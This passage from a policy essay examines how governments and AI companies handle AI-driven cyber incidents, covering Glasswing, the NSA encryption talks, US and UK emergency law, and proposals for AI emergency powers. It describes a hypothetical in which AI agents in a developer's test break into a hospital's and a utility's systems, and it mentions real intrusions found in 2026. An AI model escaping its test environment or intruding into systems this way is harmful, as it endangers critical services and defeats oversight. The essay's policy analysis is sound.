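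How much they gained is uncertain. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in Mythos' ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but it was unclear how much better Mythos was at finding them in practice. Defenders mainly need to find flaws, although a model that can exploit one also helps them decide which to repair first.

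Glasswing resembles a response network because separate organisations worked on a common danger while keeping their own chains of command. In Provan and Kenis's terms, Anthropic was the lead organisation. But it appointed itself, chose who took part, and decided when the head start would end. A hospital that used obscure software from a small supplier had no obvious way to ask to join. Still, it would be unfair to expect a company to consult everyone before restricting its own product, and restricting it was probably better than releasing it.

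The arrangement lasted only as long as the company wanted, so it is better described as a private programme with public benefits than as a network a government could rely on in its planning.

### The encryption talks

The response to a problem with encryption involved more organisations and began in secret. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the National Security Agency (NSA), the American government's codemaking and codebreaking agency, that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. They also told the Commerce Department's centre for assessing AI models. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the administration asked them to pause the work, and that it is unclear whether all of them did. AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat*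 (2026) took a later statement by the companies as a sign that their tests were continuing.

In that statement, on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said they had reported the weaknesses promptly, consulted the government on what to disclose and when, and restricted access to the findings. They also said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect the newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027, which means doing several years' work in a few months.

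The public part of the response went less smoothly. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the week before the statement. On Monday, Anthropic announced a theoretical attack on the newer standards, which independent cryptographers considered impractical. On Wednesday, the NSA called for encryption upgrades to be sped up immediately, and eight large technology companies supported it. The same day, the NSA and two other government bodies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Even cybersecurity experts struggled to tell how serious the problem was, and the price of Bitcoin plunged. The companies and the White House coordinated their statements on Saturday to avoid more confusion.

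This comes closer to a response network than Glasswing does. Rival companies and several agencies shared information and eventually agreed on what to say, and the government learned of the weaknesses in time to act. But the banks, hospitals and foreign governments that also have to replace their encryption were apparently not part of the early discussions. Secrecy was a good reason to keep the group small at first, but it meant that most of the people who had to respond learned of the problem from a confusing series of announcements.

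The request for a pause exposed a more basic weakness, the lack of any known procedure for settling a disagreement between the NSA and the companies. The NSA feared that China might steal the work. The companies, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Either side could be right, but without a procedure each company could in effect decide for itself.

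The government may have more influence than its published powers suggest. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them, "like a secret regulatory regime". VandeHei considers the cooperation over encryption smart and proactive, and the NSA has expertise that few other agencies have. But a state governor or a hospital cannot plan around a power whose limits nobody has published, and outsiders cannot check whether officials use it well.

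In September, the companies' leaders also signed an agreement at the White House to police themselves, which President Trump called "morally binding". Officials can remind a company of this promise but cannot enforce it in court.

### The plan for a "black" cyberattack

For the worst cyberattacks, the United States has a more formal arrangement. Newsweek reported in November 2026 that the government had drawn up plans for a "black"-level attack, the highest grade on its scale. The government first published the underlying National Cyber Incident Response Plan in 2016, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a draft update in December 2024, according to the Greek business site Oikonomikos Tachydromos in its account of the Newsweek article.

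The scale has six levels, from white (0) to black (5). Black means an imminent threat to critical infrastructure, government stability or lives. According to SecurityWeek, an incident at level 3 or above counts as "significant" and triggers a national response. A Cyber Unified Coordination Group then coordinates the federal agencies. According to a Newsweek passage quoted in Snyder's *The U.S. Government Has Developed A Plan*, the FBI leads the investigation, CISA offers technical help to the victims, and intelligence officials analyse the threat.

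CISA's *National Cyber Incident Response Plan* (2025) is closer to a set of rules for a network than to a scenario plan. CISA describes it as a framework for federal, state, private and international partners and, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Unveils New National Cyber Incident Response Plan*, does not intend it as step-by-step instructions. The presidential directive behind the plan leaves each agency's legal authority unchanged, so the coordination group can bring people together quickly but cannot give a developer any order that its members could not already give.

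*Who Is in Charge of Cyber Incidence Response in the Homeland*, an article from the US Army War College, examined three cyber incidents and found that two never met the threshold for a significant incident, although both had effects across the country. No coordination group was therefore required, and coordination suffered. An AI failure could easily fall below the threshold too, because its early signs may be a few odd intrusions at unrelated companies. The intrusions of 2026 would probably have scored low if assessed individually, even though several had the same cause.

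### One incident under American and British law

Suppose a Californian developer discovers on a Friday evening that AI agents in one of its tests have entered the systems of a hospital group in Ohio and an electricity distributor in Yorkshire, and that both organisations' systems have begun to malfunction. The agents run in a Californian data centre that also serves paying customers. The company thinks it can isolate the agents by morning, but officials in both countries want the whole data centre shut down at once.

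The hospital group can disconnect its own computers without asking anyone. CISA can offer specialists, but the hospitals are free to refuse them. Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel along the American east coast, had the same right and used it after a ransomware attack in 2021, when it turned down CISA's technical help and hired a private firm, according to Inkstick's *How Vulnerable Is the United States to Cyber Attacks*.

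The FBI can investigate and ask a judge for a warrant to search or seize the servers. But the main federal law against hacking applies to intentional access, and it is unclear whether anyone at the developer intended this. The president could declare a national emergency, but the law that gives presidents their broadest economic powers requires a threat largely from abroad. The Federal Trade Commission can demand documents from the developer, which would help explain the incident months later.

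California's governor may have the most direct way to act. State emergency laws often let a governor commandeer private property, which includes data centres. Nobody has tested this on an AI company, and the developer would probably challenge it in court. After seizing a building, the state would still need someone who knows which machines to turn off.

In Britain, too, the distributor can disconnect itself, and the energy secretary can give electricity companies directions to mitigate a civil emergency. The National Cyber Security Centre can advise both. COBR would meet, and under the Amber Book the Cabinet Office would coordinate until someone chose a lead department. Ministers could make emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act to disconnect a British data centre that was running copies of the agents, but only if the situation was urgent and existing law was not enough.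 The regulations would lapse after 30 days, or seven days after ministers laid them before Parliament if both Houses had not approved them by then.

None of this reaches the servers in California. British ministers would have to persuade the company to act or seek help from the US government, which might itself be asking the company to act. On the Friday night, the quickest way to stop the agents in either country would be to telephone the developer, so officials would need the right number and an answer from someone with authority to act.

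### The dispute over emergency powers

In September 2025 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, argued that the British government "does not have the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis" and relied too heavily on voluntary commitments. According to Gevao's summary in *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, the think tank wants the law to let ministers obtain information from AI companies, direct their actions and, if necessary, restrict access to a model. Companies would also have to report serious incidents and take part in regular exercises.

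The centre's claim is slightly too strong, because ministers could use the Civil Contingencies Act against a data centre in Britain. But they would have to draft regulations in the middle of the night for a technology they might not understand. A standing power to demand information would be particularly useful, because officials in the Yorkshire case would first need to know how many agents were running and whether the company could isolate them. British law could also require any developer selling in Britain to answer such questions, wherever its servers were. It could block British users' access to the technology, but not shut down a machine in California.

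The Cato Institute is more worried about what officials would do with such powers. In October 2026, it proposed that American governors should need objective evidence before declaring an emergency, such as a finding by a technical body independent of the company involved. A declaration would lapse unless the legislature approved it within a short period, such as 14 days, and each renewal would need a new vote and new evidence. Legislatures would list the powers available for AI incidents and leave out the most sweeping, including the power to commandeer property.

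Cato's best evidence comes from COVID-19. Michigan's supreme court struck down a 1945 law that let the governor extend emergencies indefinitely, and Pennsylvania's voters limited emergency declarations to 21 days unless the legislature extended them. Both changes came after governors had used the powers and the argument had become partisan. Setting limits before an AI emergency would probably be easier.

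The two proposals are more compatible than they look. The centre wants powers aimed at AI companies, while Cato objects mainly to general powers that a governor could use against anyone. A law could let officials order a developer to isolate a named system for a few days without letting them seize the developer's buildings. The Civil Contingencies Act already combines very broad powers with a seven-day limit.

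The harder disagreement is over evidence. Cato says its reforms would not prevent a governor from responding in the first hours, but it also says a developer's internal warning should not be enough without independent scrutiny. That warning may be the only evidence available in the first hours. A company that reports a danger from its own model is usually acting against its commercial interest, so its warning deserves more trust than one about a competitor's model. Legislators could allow a 72-hour order based on such a report or on evidence from a victim, and require an independent finding to extend it.

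Strong emergency powers could also make companies less willing to look for problems. Anthropic found its intrusions by searching its own records, and a developer that expected a shutdown order after every discovery might search less carefully or describe its findings more cautiously. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by requiring developers to monitor their tests, punishing concealment much more heavily than the incident itself, and limiting emergency orders to the system causing the harm.
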